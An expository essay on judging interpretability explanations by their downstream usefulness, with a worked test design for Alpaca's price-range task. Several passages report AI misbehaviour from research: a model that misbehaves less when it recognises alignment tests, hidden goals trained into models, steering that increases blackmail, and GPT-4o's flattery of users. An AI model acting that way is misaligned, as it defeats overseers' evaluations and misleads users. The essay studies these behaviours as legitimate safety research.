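Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that controls such as random weights are valuable, but that researchers tend to invent them after a new kind of claim has caught on. In his view, a practical test is available from the start, because an illusory insight should fail when someone tries to solve a problem with it, even if nobody has yet worked out what is wrong.

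Marks also worries about findings that are true but unimportant. He imagines finding that a numerical quirk in GPT-2, an early language model, makes the embedding of one rare phrase 1.00001 times as large as it should be. No control experiment would show that this finding is worthless, because it is correct. A harder case is a field whose findings matter but which may still be far from its goal. As far as Marks knows, neuroscience has yet to produce a truth serum that works better than alcohol, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the field needs a few more discoveries or a great many.

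Marks asks more interpretability researchers, though not all, to show that their findings help with a downstream use and beat simpler methods in a fair comparison. Making a model more honest would count as a downstream use, but finding a circuit would not, because by definition only an interpretability method could do it. The problem can be a toy one, as long as others could not solve it as well without the insight. He calls this practical interpretability in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*.

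Orgad and colleagues use a similar idea to grade research. They call work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions, for purposes outside interpretability, that they would not otherwise have made. Work can be more or less actionable in two respects, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well experiments support the claim that the action is useful.

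A paper that reported an IIA of 0.88 and added that the subspace might help with honesty would rank low on both. Orgad and colleagues do not dismiss such work. They cite an early account of a transformer's MLP layers as a kind of memory that pairs keys with values. The account included no recommended action, but later researchers used it to design methods for editing facts, which rank high on both. A low rank therefore reflects what researchers have done with a finding so far, and later uses of the same finding can change it.

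The most debated version is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and his team published in December 2025. The team had given up fully reverse-engineering networks as its main goal. It now ties each project to a distant goal, such as detecting deception in future models, and to a proxy task, which measures progress towards that goal on today's models.

The team's work on sparse autoencoders illustrates what it thinks was wrong with its earlier approach. For much of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder with few active features could rebuild activations. The error fell, but the researchers could not say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be for any purpose. They learned more by testing a practical prediction, that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was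 mostly false, but autoencoders did prove useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model distinguishes people and places it knows about from those it does not.

Google DeepMind's notion of a task is broader than Marks's. A task can be as simple as predicting that an intervention will have a particular effect, which seems to include interchange interventions. But in the same post, Google DeepMind asks researchers not to state their evidence purely in interpretability terms. It prefers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" to the claim that a feature is causally meaningful and seems to represent some concept. An IIA score on colour questions falls between the two, since the model's answers are ordinary behaviour but nobody wants to change them.

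### Understanding that comes before any use

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford objects to the demand for quick applications. He notes that people thought number theory was irrelevant until modern encryption, and thought the same of information theory until digital communication. He expects deep causal theories to lead eventually to new techniques and products. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post makes a similar point, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

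These examples are all successes, so they can't show how often useless-looking theories become useful. Marks imagines a conversation about information theory between its founder, Claude Shannon, and the head of AT&T, where Shannon worked. Shannon could say that the theory is interesting, or that it helps solve other problems in information theory. Marks finds both answers weak and thinks interpretability researchers give them too often. He recommends answering that the theory solves some problem, however small, that nobody else can solve.

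One critic replied that Shannon's first answer was the best, because a theory's elegance is a good guide to how widely it will apply. Marks disagreed because mathematics is full of elegant structures with no known use. He granted that, after some point, another application may be weaker evidence than elegance, but he thinks the first application is stronger evidence. That seems right for interpretability, where elegance has been a poor guide to truth. For example, "the sum of two numbers followed by a third" is an elegant but incorrect description of the adding network.

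*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) recounts how Galileo used his telescope to show the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles out at sea, and the impressed senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical purpose, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau uses the story to argue that researchers should follow their curiosity, but it also fits the argument for judging explanations by what they let us do. Anyone in Venice could check the telescope by waiting for the ships to arrive, and this gave people some reason to trust what it showed of Jupiter, which they could not check.

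The objection establishes that a finding with no known use may be true and valuable. That is compatible with the argument, which only requires that use be good evidence. The two sides are also closer than their titles suggest. Potts wants more concrete wins, and says that interpretability has already helped to improve image classifiers and alternatives to the transformer. He concedes that AI safety still lacks a success story. When an update made GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extremely flattering to its users, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without needing to find a circuit, as far as is publicly known. Nanda's team agree that some of the field should follow pure curiosity, but say that too much of it already does.

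Leo Gao, in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, gives a different reason for wanting understanding first. If nobody knows why a fix works, it may stop working without warning, but someone who understands it can tell which changes to the model would break it. Gao also thinks researchers can keep improving their internal standards. He says every existing method still scores zero on the strictest metrics devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This bears on the second premise, since empty explanations may have passed only because the tests were easy.

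A critic replied that full understanding is probably out of reach, because a large model contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind, and that a more modest goal would be hard to distinguish from pragmatic interpretability. Gao's first point may be easier to settle than this exchange suggests. If understanding a fix helps people foresee when it will fail, then people with the explanation should be better than people without it at predicting failures, which is itself a downstream use.

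### When the task becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a mostly favourable review of Google DeepMind's post, describes this as the risk present throughout the approach. The post itself gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark and miss any deliberate deception.

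*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* takes the worry further. It argues that when research is judged both on understanding and on improving a chosen metric, the metric tends to take over. Methods that look inside a model have extra overhead, yet they must compete with methods that do not. The research that survives is whatever does best on the metric, and it may not have taught anyone anything. The essay's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, which translate activations into readable text. Anthropic warns that the text may describe structure that is not in the activation. Such a tool could be useful, but it would not show which part of the activation led to which part of the description.

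Goodhart's law applies at least as much to explanation scores. Distributed alignment search (DAS) directly optimizes interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so only limiting the alignment map and testing on new pairs guard against overfitting. Researchers can usually hold back a practical task until the explanation is finished, and this matters more than whether the task is practical. If they chose a subspace because it made a model more honest, the honesty test can no longer count as evidence for the explanation.

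As Google DeepMind describes it, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works roughly this way. The team explores freely and uses objective tasks as a final check, and Lindsey is wary of letting those tasks guide the research. In one project, the team steered a model so that it no longer suspected it was being tested, then measured how often it misbehaved. Searching for the steering vector that produced the most misbehaviour would have ruined the measurement.

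A task can be about understanding a model and still reward something else. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. The colleagues had a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so some of the successful approaches amounted to a clever text search. Nanda's team think the experiment was valuable anyway.

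### Failures that are hard to interpret

An explanation may fail in use because the task was a poor choice. Marks expects ordinary machine learning to do better than interpretability on any problem that people can easily detect from a model's behaviour, because they can collect examples and train the problem away. If a method based on an explanation did worse than fine-tuning on such a problem, that would be weak evidence against the explanation.

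Suppose a real explanation would succeed at a task 15% of the time and an empty one 10%. A failure then multiplies the odds that the explanation is real by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, which barely changes them. A success multiplies them by only 1.5. Researchers can guard against such uninformative tests by saying beforehand why a true explanation should help. Google DeepMind's team had done this for their classifiers, so their disappointing result provided some evidence. But it didn't show whether the problem was the autoencoder features or the assumption that interpretable classifiers would be more robust.

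Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that different uses also require different things of an explanation. Classifying inputs requires only a flat boundary in activation space that separates the two classes. Steering may need only the right subspace, even if the directions inside it mix several related concepts. Editing a single fact requires telling the individual components apart. If this is correct, a subspace that is useless for editing could still be good enough for steering. Joshi and colleagues present the exact requirements as an open research question.

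### Success for the wrong reason

The most serious objection is to the third premise. In both the three-neuron network and the adding network, a direction that misrepresented the computation still gave full control over the output. People can also steer a model along a direction without having a high-level model to go with it. Similarly, they can successfully edit a fact in a place where the model does not seem to store it.

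Marks gives an awkward example from his own work. He and his colleagues wanted a classifier to identify people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, even though gender and profession matched perfectly in the labelled data. They found internal units that seemed to respond to gender, removed them, and trained the classifier on what was left. This worked better than the only reasonable alternative they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well. He now worries that the method is an elaborate form of word deletion, much as some saliency maps were an elaborate form of edge detection.

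The success was real, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation than it first seemed, because a method that uses no insight into the model could match it. This is the main reason to insist on strong baselines, which help show how likely a success would be if the explanation captured nothing about the model.

The same property that makes an explanation uninformative about a model might even make it useful. Adebayo and colleagues mention a medical system that used Guided Backprop as one step in finding shadows in ultrasound images. A map that mostly traces edges could plausibly help find shadows while showing almost nothing about how the classifier works.

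The work on test awareness raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The increase may show how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test, but the vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour and caused the increase directly. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that the vector did this, but say that anyone doing such work should check for it.

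Joshi and colleagues offer a general way to think about such cases. They start from the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates questions about correlation, about the effects of interventions, and about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence for one kind of question does not settle the next. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

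| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from activations | Refusal can be read off at this layer | Whether the model computes refusal there |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the model's own mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new attacks |
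| On one prompt where the model wrongly complied, a given change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

On this view, a vector that reliably steers a model gives us a way to control its behaviour. The claim that the model represents the corresponding concept is stronger. Evidence for it, according to Joshi and colleagues, would be that the vector works on new kinds of input, has specific effects and, ideally, is part of a causal abstraction in which interventions on it combine properly with the rest of the computation. They want causal abstraction to support the interpretation of practical success, which reverses Marks's argument that practical success should support explanations.

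They apply the same reasoning to pragmatic interpretability, arguing that success on a proxy task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also have solved the proxy but would fail at the real goal. This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes that an explanation is true just because it worked. It is a weaker objection to the claim that success is evidence, because success on each additional kind of task rules out some alternatives. For example, deleting words would not remove a bias that has no telltale words, so if a method also removed that kind of bias, its success would be harder to attribute to word deletion.

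In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. The figure is rough because it depends on how they classified verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers probably use loosely.

The second half of the conclusion, that the size of a success indicates how much a finding matters, is weaker than the first. The size depends on the task and on the baselines used for comparison. The biography result shrank when someone thought of a better baseline, although the model and the method had not changed.

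### Three readings of the thesis

People who want to ground explanation scores in use may mean any of three things, and the objections affect them differently.

The mildest reading is that practical success is evidence for a score. An IIA of 0.88 keeps its meaning, and practical success gives an independent reason to think that the agreement with the high-level model is not an accident. Orgad and colleagues appear to hold a similar view. Their criteria include how a method compares with ordinary ones such as prompting, and whether interventions on the identified components have the predicted effects. This reading can be tested. If researchers measured both IIA and practical success for many subspaces and found no relation between them, they would have to stop treating a high IIA as a sign of usefulness. The reading is also compatible with some empty explanations succeeding, as long as real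 ones succeed more often.

On a stronger reading, a score of 0.88 has no definite meaning until someone says what the explanation is for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes close to this view. It treats every explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, which researchers fit to a declared task. The task consists of a distribution of questions, a class of permitted explanations and a measure of error, and IIA is one special case. The paper does not require the questions to be practical, but someone with a practical purpose could choose questions that match it.

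The mix of test cases can matter a great deal. Suppose an intervention makes 90% of the changes it should and leaves alone 95% of the answers it should not touch. On a balanced set of pairs, its IIA is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90, or about 0.93. Now suppose someone uses it to correct a model that gets one question in a hundred wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, the intervention corrects 9 of the 10 that are wrong and disturbs about 50 of the other 990. Its IIA on this mix rises to 0.95, but an intervention that did nothing would score 0.99. The same subspace looks good in the first setting and harmful in the second, and no one could tell from the 0.93 alone whether using it would help or do harm.

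The most radical reading is that use should replace the score. Google DeepMind's post partly supports this reading. It proposes judging even ambitious reverse-engineering by results on tasks and "not approximation error", though elsewhere it asks only that researchers look beyond approximation error. Researchers whose sole aim is to change a model's behaviour would lose little by dropping the score, and it would no longer matter to them whether the explanation is true. But Goodhart's law would then apply fully, because they would have no second measurement to check against the first. They also couldn't distinguish the two directions in the three-neuron network, which flip the output equally well, until some change to the model made one of them stop working.

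## How to design a downstream test for a causal abstraction claim

To test whether a variable located in a network with good interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is useful, a team has to choose a task, a way of intervening, competing methods and a metric. It should make these choices before it sees any results, because afterwards it can usually find some task on which a given subspace looks good.

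### The price-range study

Alpaca is a language model with 7 billion parameters, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) investigated how it decides whether a price lies in a range. The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes if an item costs between, for example, 2.50 and 7.50 dollars, and no otherwise, and then gives a price. All amounts lie between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars, and the ranges are 2.50 to 7.50 dollars wide because Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower and wider ones. Alpaca answers about 85% of these prompts correctly.

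The researchers compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| High-level model | What the located variables hold | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | That check, and whether the price is below the upper bound | 0.86 |
| Midpoint distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds, stored together | 0.72 |

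An extension of distributed alignment search (DAS) found the subspaces and also learned how many dimensions each variable needs. The cut-off between dimensions inside and outside the subspace starts out blurred and sharpens during training. In successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the activation space, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions.

The two boundary models scored much higher than the other two, and the gap widens when each score is compared with its baseline. With a random rotation in place of the learned one, IIA is about 0.50 for the boundary models and 0.60 for the others. All four scores are somewhat inflated, since each is the highest across seven layers and several token positions, and the best of three training runs. The 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy, which can happen because a swap sometimes puts the network in a state from which it answers better.

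An example from Wu and colleagues shows how demanding a single prediction can be. In the base prompt, the range is 2.50 to 7.50 and the price is 1.50. In the source prompt, the range is 3.50 to 8.50 and the price is 9.50. The correct answer to both is "no". But the source price is above its lower bound, so copying the result of that check into the base should change the answer to "yes".

This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with each bound. The researchers did not use the subspace for a practical purpose, so what follows is a proposal for how someone could.

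### Write the claim down

The claim should be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. For example, it could say that, for prices and ranges like those in the study, a particular subspace at layer 10 and token position 75 in Alpaca holds the result of the lower-bound check, and that later layers combine it with the upper-bound check to produce the answer. "Alpaca checks the lower bound" is too vague. Wu and colleagues found the checks fully worked out at layer 10 and position 75, where IIA for the left and right boundary model was 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one.

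The claim should also state the range of inputs and interventions it covers. Asiaee compares a small network that classifies handwritten digits with a pruned version that lacks half the units of one layer. The two networks agreed in 99% of tests when each remaining unit had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was one in two. A paper that reported either figure without the swap rate would mislead its readers.

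### Work out what should change

The high-level model determines which answers a use should change. Let $L$ be true if the price is above the lower bound and $U$ be true if it is below the upper bound. The algorithm answers "yes" when

$$L \wedge U$$

If an experimenter sets $L$ to true on every prompt, Alpaca's answer should depend on $U$ alone. The answer should change only for prices below the lower bound, from "no" to "yes", because those prices are also below the upper bound.

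It helps to work out what other explanations would predict for the same intervention. Suppose the experimenter takes the value for "true" from source prompts like the one with the price of 9.50, where the lower-bound check is true but the answer is "no". For a range of 2.50 to 7.50, the predictions are:

| Price | Answer before | If the subspace holds the lower-bound check | If it holds the final answer | If the change just pushes Alpaca towards "yes" |
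|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5.00 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9.50 | No | No | No | Yes |

A test that used only prices below the lower bound could not distinguish the claimed effect from a general push towards "yes". The test also needs plenty of prices above the upper bound, where the intervention should have no effect.

The test should include some prompts unrelated to prices. The algorithm makes no predictions about them, but a user would not want the intervention to worsen Alpaca's spelling corrections. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used 50 unrelated prompts to measure how much steering disturbed a model's other predictions.

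Alpaca's existing mistakes also complicate the scoring. If it already says "yes" to a price of 1.50, the intervention has nothing to correct. The simplest solution is to base the main result on prompts that Alpaca answers correctly before the intervention and report the rest separately.

### Pick a goal that does not mention interpretability

The goal of the test should be that Alpaca says "yes" to every price below the upper bound and otherwise behaves as before. Anyone can check this from the answers alone and can try to achieve it with a new prompt or more training. "Set the lower-bound variable to true" is a poor goal because only someone who has located the variable can attempt it.

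This is a toy goal, since a user who didn't care about the lower bound could leave it out of the question. That need not matter if the comparison with other methods is fair.

### Fix the subspace before testing

The team should next settle every detail of the intervention: the layer, the subspace, the value that stands for "true", and a rule for finding the right token in a prompt of a different length. One way to set the value is to average the activations over many source prompts in which the check is true. If $m$ is that average and $P$ projects onto the subspace, the intervention replaces each activation $h$ with

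$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = (I-P)\,h + P\,m$$

The average might be a value that no real prompt produces, so copying from a single source prompt is also sensible to try. The team should choose between these options on separate data. Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples, used 200 to monitor training and kept 1,000 for the final test. A downstream test needs another set, because the IIA test set may already have influenced the choice of layer.

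The downstream task can also leak into training in a less obvious way. When DAS trains on a base price of 1.50 and a source price of 9.50, it adjusts the subspace until Alpaca answers "yes" to the 1.50. The downstream use requires the same change, so DAS has in effect trained on the task. One could avoid this by leaving out every training pair whose swap changes the check from false to true. DAS would then learn only from pairs that change the check from true to false or leave it as it is, and the downstream test would change it from false to true. A subspace that holds the check should work in both directions, but one that DAS had merely fitted to the training answers might well fail the test.

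### Test on new phrasings

An intervention that works only on the training template is of little use, and it is weak evidence for the algorithm. Wu and colleagues tested their alignments on several changes to the prompt without retraining the rotation:

- They trained an alignment on the range 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second.
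- They put irrelevant sentences at the start of the prompt, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap." The highest IIA was 0.83, compared with 0.86 in the main experiment.
- They asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The highest IIA was again 0.83.

Of the three changes, the change of answer words is probably the most informative, since a subspace that only made the word "yes" more likely should not make Alpaca output "True". But IIA dropped in the top layers at the last token, presumably because the network has started to select the output word by then. A downstream test could repeat all three changes and add larger changes to the instruction, such as "Say yes if the price is at least 2.50 and no more than 7.50."

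### Compare with methods that have the same access and data

In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks distinguishes three kinds of demonstration. In a "fair fight", the interpretability method has to beat other methods with the same data and the same access to the model. In a "no holds barred" comparison, competing methods can use any approach to the problem, including collecting new data. A demonstration "in the wild" addresses a problem people actually have.

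Marks's own work on the profession classifier was a fair fight, because no method could use data that separated gender from profession. He says his method would certainly lose a no-holds-barred comparison, since a competitor could write synthetic biographies that isolate gender. He asks only for fair fights, which he thinks provide most of the validation. He thinks the other two kinds raise the separate question of which problems are likely to occur in practice.

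For the price task, a fair fight would include at least these baselines:

1. A prompt that tells Alpaca to ignore the lower bound, with and without worked examples.
2. Fine-tuning on the same prompts that DAS used, with the same restrictions on what the answers reveal.
3. A steering vector, calculated as the average activation when the price is above the lower bound minus the average when it is below. This uses the network's activations but no high-level model.
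4. A script that replaces the lower bound with 0.00 before Alpaca reads the prompt.

The script resembles the word deletion that matched Marks's method on the biographies. It may make some errors, because changing the range from 2.00–9.00 to 0.00–9.00 widens it to 9 dollars, and Alpaca is unreliable on ranges wider than 7.50. But it could easily beat every other method. The team should decide beforehand whether the imagined user can edit prompts, since excluding the script after it has won would make the comparison worthless.

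The restrictions on data matter most for fine-tuning. If the training set contains prices below the lower bound labelled "yes", fine-tuning will probably easily outperform the intervention, and we will learn little about the subspace. Without such examples, fine-tuning has no direct way to learn the new behaviour, but the intervention can still produce it if the claim about the algorithm is right.

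An intervention can pass part of the test even if it doesn't beat the script. In comments on a related post, Marks distinguishes between using a downstream task to show that a method works as intended and using it to show that the method outperforms the alternatives. If the intervention and the script both change the right answers, the intervention has worked as intended. To show that it does more than the script, the team would need a case where the script fails, such as a prompt that gives the lower bound indirectly ("more than a cup of coffee, which costs 2.50").

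### Add controls

Baselines show whether someone could achieve the goal without the explanation, and controls show whether the intervention's success depends on the explanation being right.

The simplest control replaces the learned subspace with a random one of the same size, which should receive the same treatment, including the same choice of source prompts. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a control of this kind for steering models on questions that invite common misconceptions. Across six models, steering along the learned direction improved results on 617 held-out questions by 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points. Its advantage over steering along a direction at right angles to it was 4.1 to 9.6 points. These ranges imply that the right-angled direction made results worse in at least one model, so comparing the learned direction only with no steering would have understated its advantage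 in that model.

An untrained network can be used to check the search. Wu and colleagues ran their method on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights, which scores near zero on the price task. IIA reached 69% at some tokens, but always giving the more common answer would score 66%. They could equally well find subspaces that made the network answer "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". When they changed the prompts, or applied the subspace to a network with different random weights, IIA fell to 0%. Without new phrasings, 69% would have looked like a good score, which is a good reason to run them on the untrained network too.

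The most informative control is probably a wrong algorithm, because it can predict different side effects. Suppose Alpaca stored the midpoint of the range and accepted any price within a set distance of it. For the range 2.50 to 7.50, the midpoint is 5.00 and the distance is 2.50. To make Alpaca accept a price of 1.50, an experimenter could lower the midpoint to 2.50, but Alpaca would then accept everything from 0.00 to 5.00 and start rejecting 6.00. Changing the midpoint cannot remove the lower bound without also moving the upper one.

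A team could therefore run DAS for the midpoint model and try to use the resulting subspace for the same goal. If intervening on it made the model accept 1.50 without changing its answer for 6.00, success would no longer favour the boundary model. If the boundary subspace succeeded and the midpoint subspace either failed in the way the algebra predicts or had no consistent effect, the evidence for boundary checks would be considerably stronger than the IIA scores alone.

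### Decide what a wrong change costs

Suppose the team tests the intervention on 200 prompts, of which 50 should change from "no" to "yes" and 150 should stay the same. The best baseline is a prompt telling Alpaca to ignore the lower bound. These results are invented:

| | Right changes (of 50) | Wrong changes (of 150) | Net score if a wrong change costs 1 | Net score if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
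| Intervention | 42 | 6 | 36 | 24 |
| Prompt | 47 | 9 | 38 | 20 |

Each right change earns one point. If each wrong change loses one point, the prompt scores 38 and the intervention scores 36. If each wrong change loses three points, the intervention scores 24 and the prompt scores 20. The two methods tie when each wrong change loses 5/3 points (about 1.67).

Either penalty for a wrong change could be reasonable. A shopper who wants a list of affordable items might hardly mind an extra one, but a company that approves purchases automatically might mind a lot. Whether the intervention is useful depends on the penalty, so the team should state it before the test. If the team can't settle on one, it can report the right and wrong changes separately, along with the penalty at which the ranking reverses.

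IIA already contains a cost, although papers rarely mention it. As before, $u$ is the share of items whose answer should stay the same, and $k$ and $c$ are the success rates on those items and on the rest. If a wrong change costs $w$, the net score per item is

$$V = (1-u)\,c - w\,u\,(1-k)$$

When $w = 1$, this reduces to

$$V = \mathrm{IIA} - u$$

This holds for the invented numbers. The intervention gives the predicted answer on 42 + 144 = 186 of the 200 prompts, or 0.93. Subtracting $u = 0.75$ leaves 0.18 per prompt, or 36 points in total. Picking the subspace with the highest IIA is therefore best for a user who minds a wrong change exactly as much as a missed one, and whose prompts have the same mix as the test. A score can be tied to a use only relative to how much the user minds each kind of error. For a user who minds wrong changes three times as much as missed ones, a subspace with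 a lower IIA may be better.

### Report the uncertainty

With only 200 prompts, neither ranking in the invented example is secure. Both methods should be tested on the same prompts, so that the comparison depends only on prompts where their results differ. In the most favourable case, the baseline gets right every prompt that the intervention gets right among the 50, and the intervention's 6 wrong changes are among the baseline's 9. The methods then differ on just eight prompts, five in the baseline's favour and three in the intervention's, a split that chance could easily produce. To establish the intervention's lead when each wrong change has a weight of 3, the team would need roughly 1,500 prompts in this favourable case, and about 7,000 if the methods fail on entirely different prompts. A program can generate as many price questions as the test needs.

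Asiaee's main concern is that researchers often look at the results as they arrive and stop when they like what they see. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance. Checking repeatedly offers many chances for a lucky run, so an interval computed at a convenient moment misses the true value more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence avoids this because it is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. In the simplest version, the interval for a score between 0 and 1 after $n$ tests extends on either side by

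$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

with $\delta = 0.05$. The $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so all the looks together share a single 5% allowance for error. After 200 tests the margin is about 19 percentage points, compared with 10 for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample size.

Such wide margins would make most tests useless, so Asiaee recommends a more efficient method based on betting. For each possible value of the score, the tester imagines a gambler who bets that the value is wrong, and rules the value out once the gambler's money has grown twentyfold. This takes far fewer tests when results vary little. Establishing that one of the pruned digit classifiers agreed with the original at least 90% of the time took 64 tests with betting and 1,141 with the simple method. Two other simplified networks differed by 0.033. The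 margin was 0.067 with the simple method and 0.016 with betting, so only betting could support the claim that one network was better.

A team may also want to run more tests where it expects failures. For example, the intervention may often fail for prices just below the lower bound. If such prices make up 10% of the prompts in the original claim but 40% of those tested, each should count a quarter as much in the average, and each of the others one and a half times as much. With this reweighting, the extra tests on likely failures don't bias the estimate of the score for the original claim. Asiaee proposes always drawing some of the tests from the original distribution, which keeps the weights from becoming too large. In a direct comparison, this targeted sampling typically took more tests than plain random sampling to reach a verdict.

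Searching over many subspaces requires a further correction, the simplest of which divides the 5% allowance by the number of candidates. In the Alpaca study, seven layers and three training runs make 21 candidates for each high-level model, even at a single token position. With 1,000 test examples, the correction widens the simplest fixed-sample margin from about 4 to 6 percentage points. The intervals around 0.86 for the left and right boundary model and 0.72 for bracket identity still don't overlap, but those around 0.90 and 0.86 do. Counting the token positions would widen the intervals slightly more.

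Asiaee points out that a precise estimate of a score does not show that the score captures the network's causal structure.

### Test whether IIA itself carries information

A successful downstream test supports one claim about one subspace. It doesn't show that IIA predicts usefulness, because a subspace with a lower IIA might have done just as well. To test that, a team has to measure IIA and downstream performance for many subspaces, including some with low IIA.

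On the price task, the team could test 140 subspaces by combining seven layers, five subspace sizes and four ways of choosing the subspace: DAS, the difference between average activations, the directions of greatest variation, and random directions. For each subspace, the team would measure IIA on one set of prompts and the net score in use on another, with a penalty chosen beforehand. It would then calculate the correlation between IIA and the net score across the subspaces.

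The use must differ in substance from the IIA test. With the same prompts, the same swaps and a cost of 1, the net score in the formula above equals IIA minus a constant, so the two would correlate perfectly by construction and the correlation would show nothing. New phrasings, one fixed value for "true", unrelated prompts and a cost other than 1 all make the comparison more informative.

Billa's study has the same design, with a different score in place of IIA. The score measures how often a model's final output step, applied to the activation at an earlier layer, already gives the right answer. Billa compared it with the effect of steering at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2 2B, for five kinds of task. The study illustrates several problems that a test of IIA would also face:

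- **Depth.** The score and the steering effect both rose in later layers. Over all 130 combinations of task and layer, their rank correlation was 0.78. A partial correlation that controlled for layer was 0.51.
- **Neighbouring layers.** Billa shuffled the steering effects within each task 10,000 times and never got a correlation as high as the real one. But adjacent layers behave alike and shuffling destroys this similarity, so the test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Billa relies on the partial correlation for this reason.
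- **Subspaces that do nothing.** In a second experiment, with 24 simpler and more uniform tasks, the correlation across tasks was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Some tasks had a score near zero and no steering effect, which raises the correlation. Without them it fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones.
- **Differences between tasks.** Across the original tasks, which varied in format and in the number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18. Billa designed the uniform ones to remove these differences. For IIA, one should at least subtract each task's floor before comparing tasks.

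The size of the subspace is another likely confounder. A larger subspace copies more from the source prompt, which tends to increase both control and side effects. *The Confidence Manifold* also warns that successful steering shows only that a direction affects the output, not that a few dimensions are enough to hold the variable. Testing whether a few are enough requires varying the number of dimensions.

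The method matters because DAS trains its subspaces to maximise IIA and the others don't. If DAS had the highest IIA but did no better in the downstream test than a difference of averages, the extra IIA would probably reflect the training objective. The team should therefore look at the relation between IIA and downstream success within each method as well as across all of them. It should also check whether a score that is easier to compute predicts success equally well. Probe accuracy may not predict it well. In Billa's experiments, a probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect.

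The possible results would mean quite different things:

| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| IIA and success rise together, even among subspaces with the same layer, size and method | IIA carries information about this use, and researchers can screen subspaces with it |
| The relation disappears once layer is taken into account | Depth drives both, and choosing a good layer would work as well as measuring IIA |
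| Low IIA goes with failure, but success varies widely among subspaces with high IIA | A high IIA is necessary for this use but not sufficient |
| IIA is high, but success falls sharply on new phrasings | The search fitted the prompts on which the team measured IIA |
| Some subspaces succeed despite a low IIA | The use does not depend on the algorithm, so its success is weak evidence for it |
| No relation at all | IIA is not a useful guide to this task, if the measurements were precise enough to show one |

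The condition in the last row is easy to overlook. With 50 prompts that should change, a success rate of 84% has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the true success rates of the subspaces have a standard deviation of about five points, about half of the variance in the measured rates is noise. Even a perfect relation between IIA and success would then produce a correlation of only about 0.7. A weak relation could go undetected, especially if all the subspaces had an IIA between 0.85 and 0.90.

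The 140 subspaces are also far fewer than 140 independent pieces of evidence, because they come from one network and one task, and many overlap. Repeating the experiment with 20 variables in several networks would be more informative than adding another thousand subspaces for Alpaca's lower bound.

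## Steering a model through a variable located by interchange

Causal abstraction theory predicts part of the relation between interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and usefulness. According to Geiger and colleagues, a successful interchange analysis implies an ability to control the network, but the reverse does not hold. An interchange intervention only writes values that the network computed on some input, whereas steering can write any value.

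### From interchange to control

Suppose a subspace encodes the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, with an IIA of 100%. To make the model choose the third option, an experimenter can take any prompt whose correct option is third and copy its activation in that subspace into the current run. This is steering with a source prompt instead of a fixed vector. Perfect IIA means that it works for every pair of prompts in the test.

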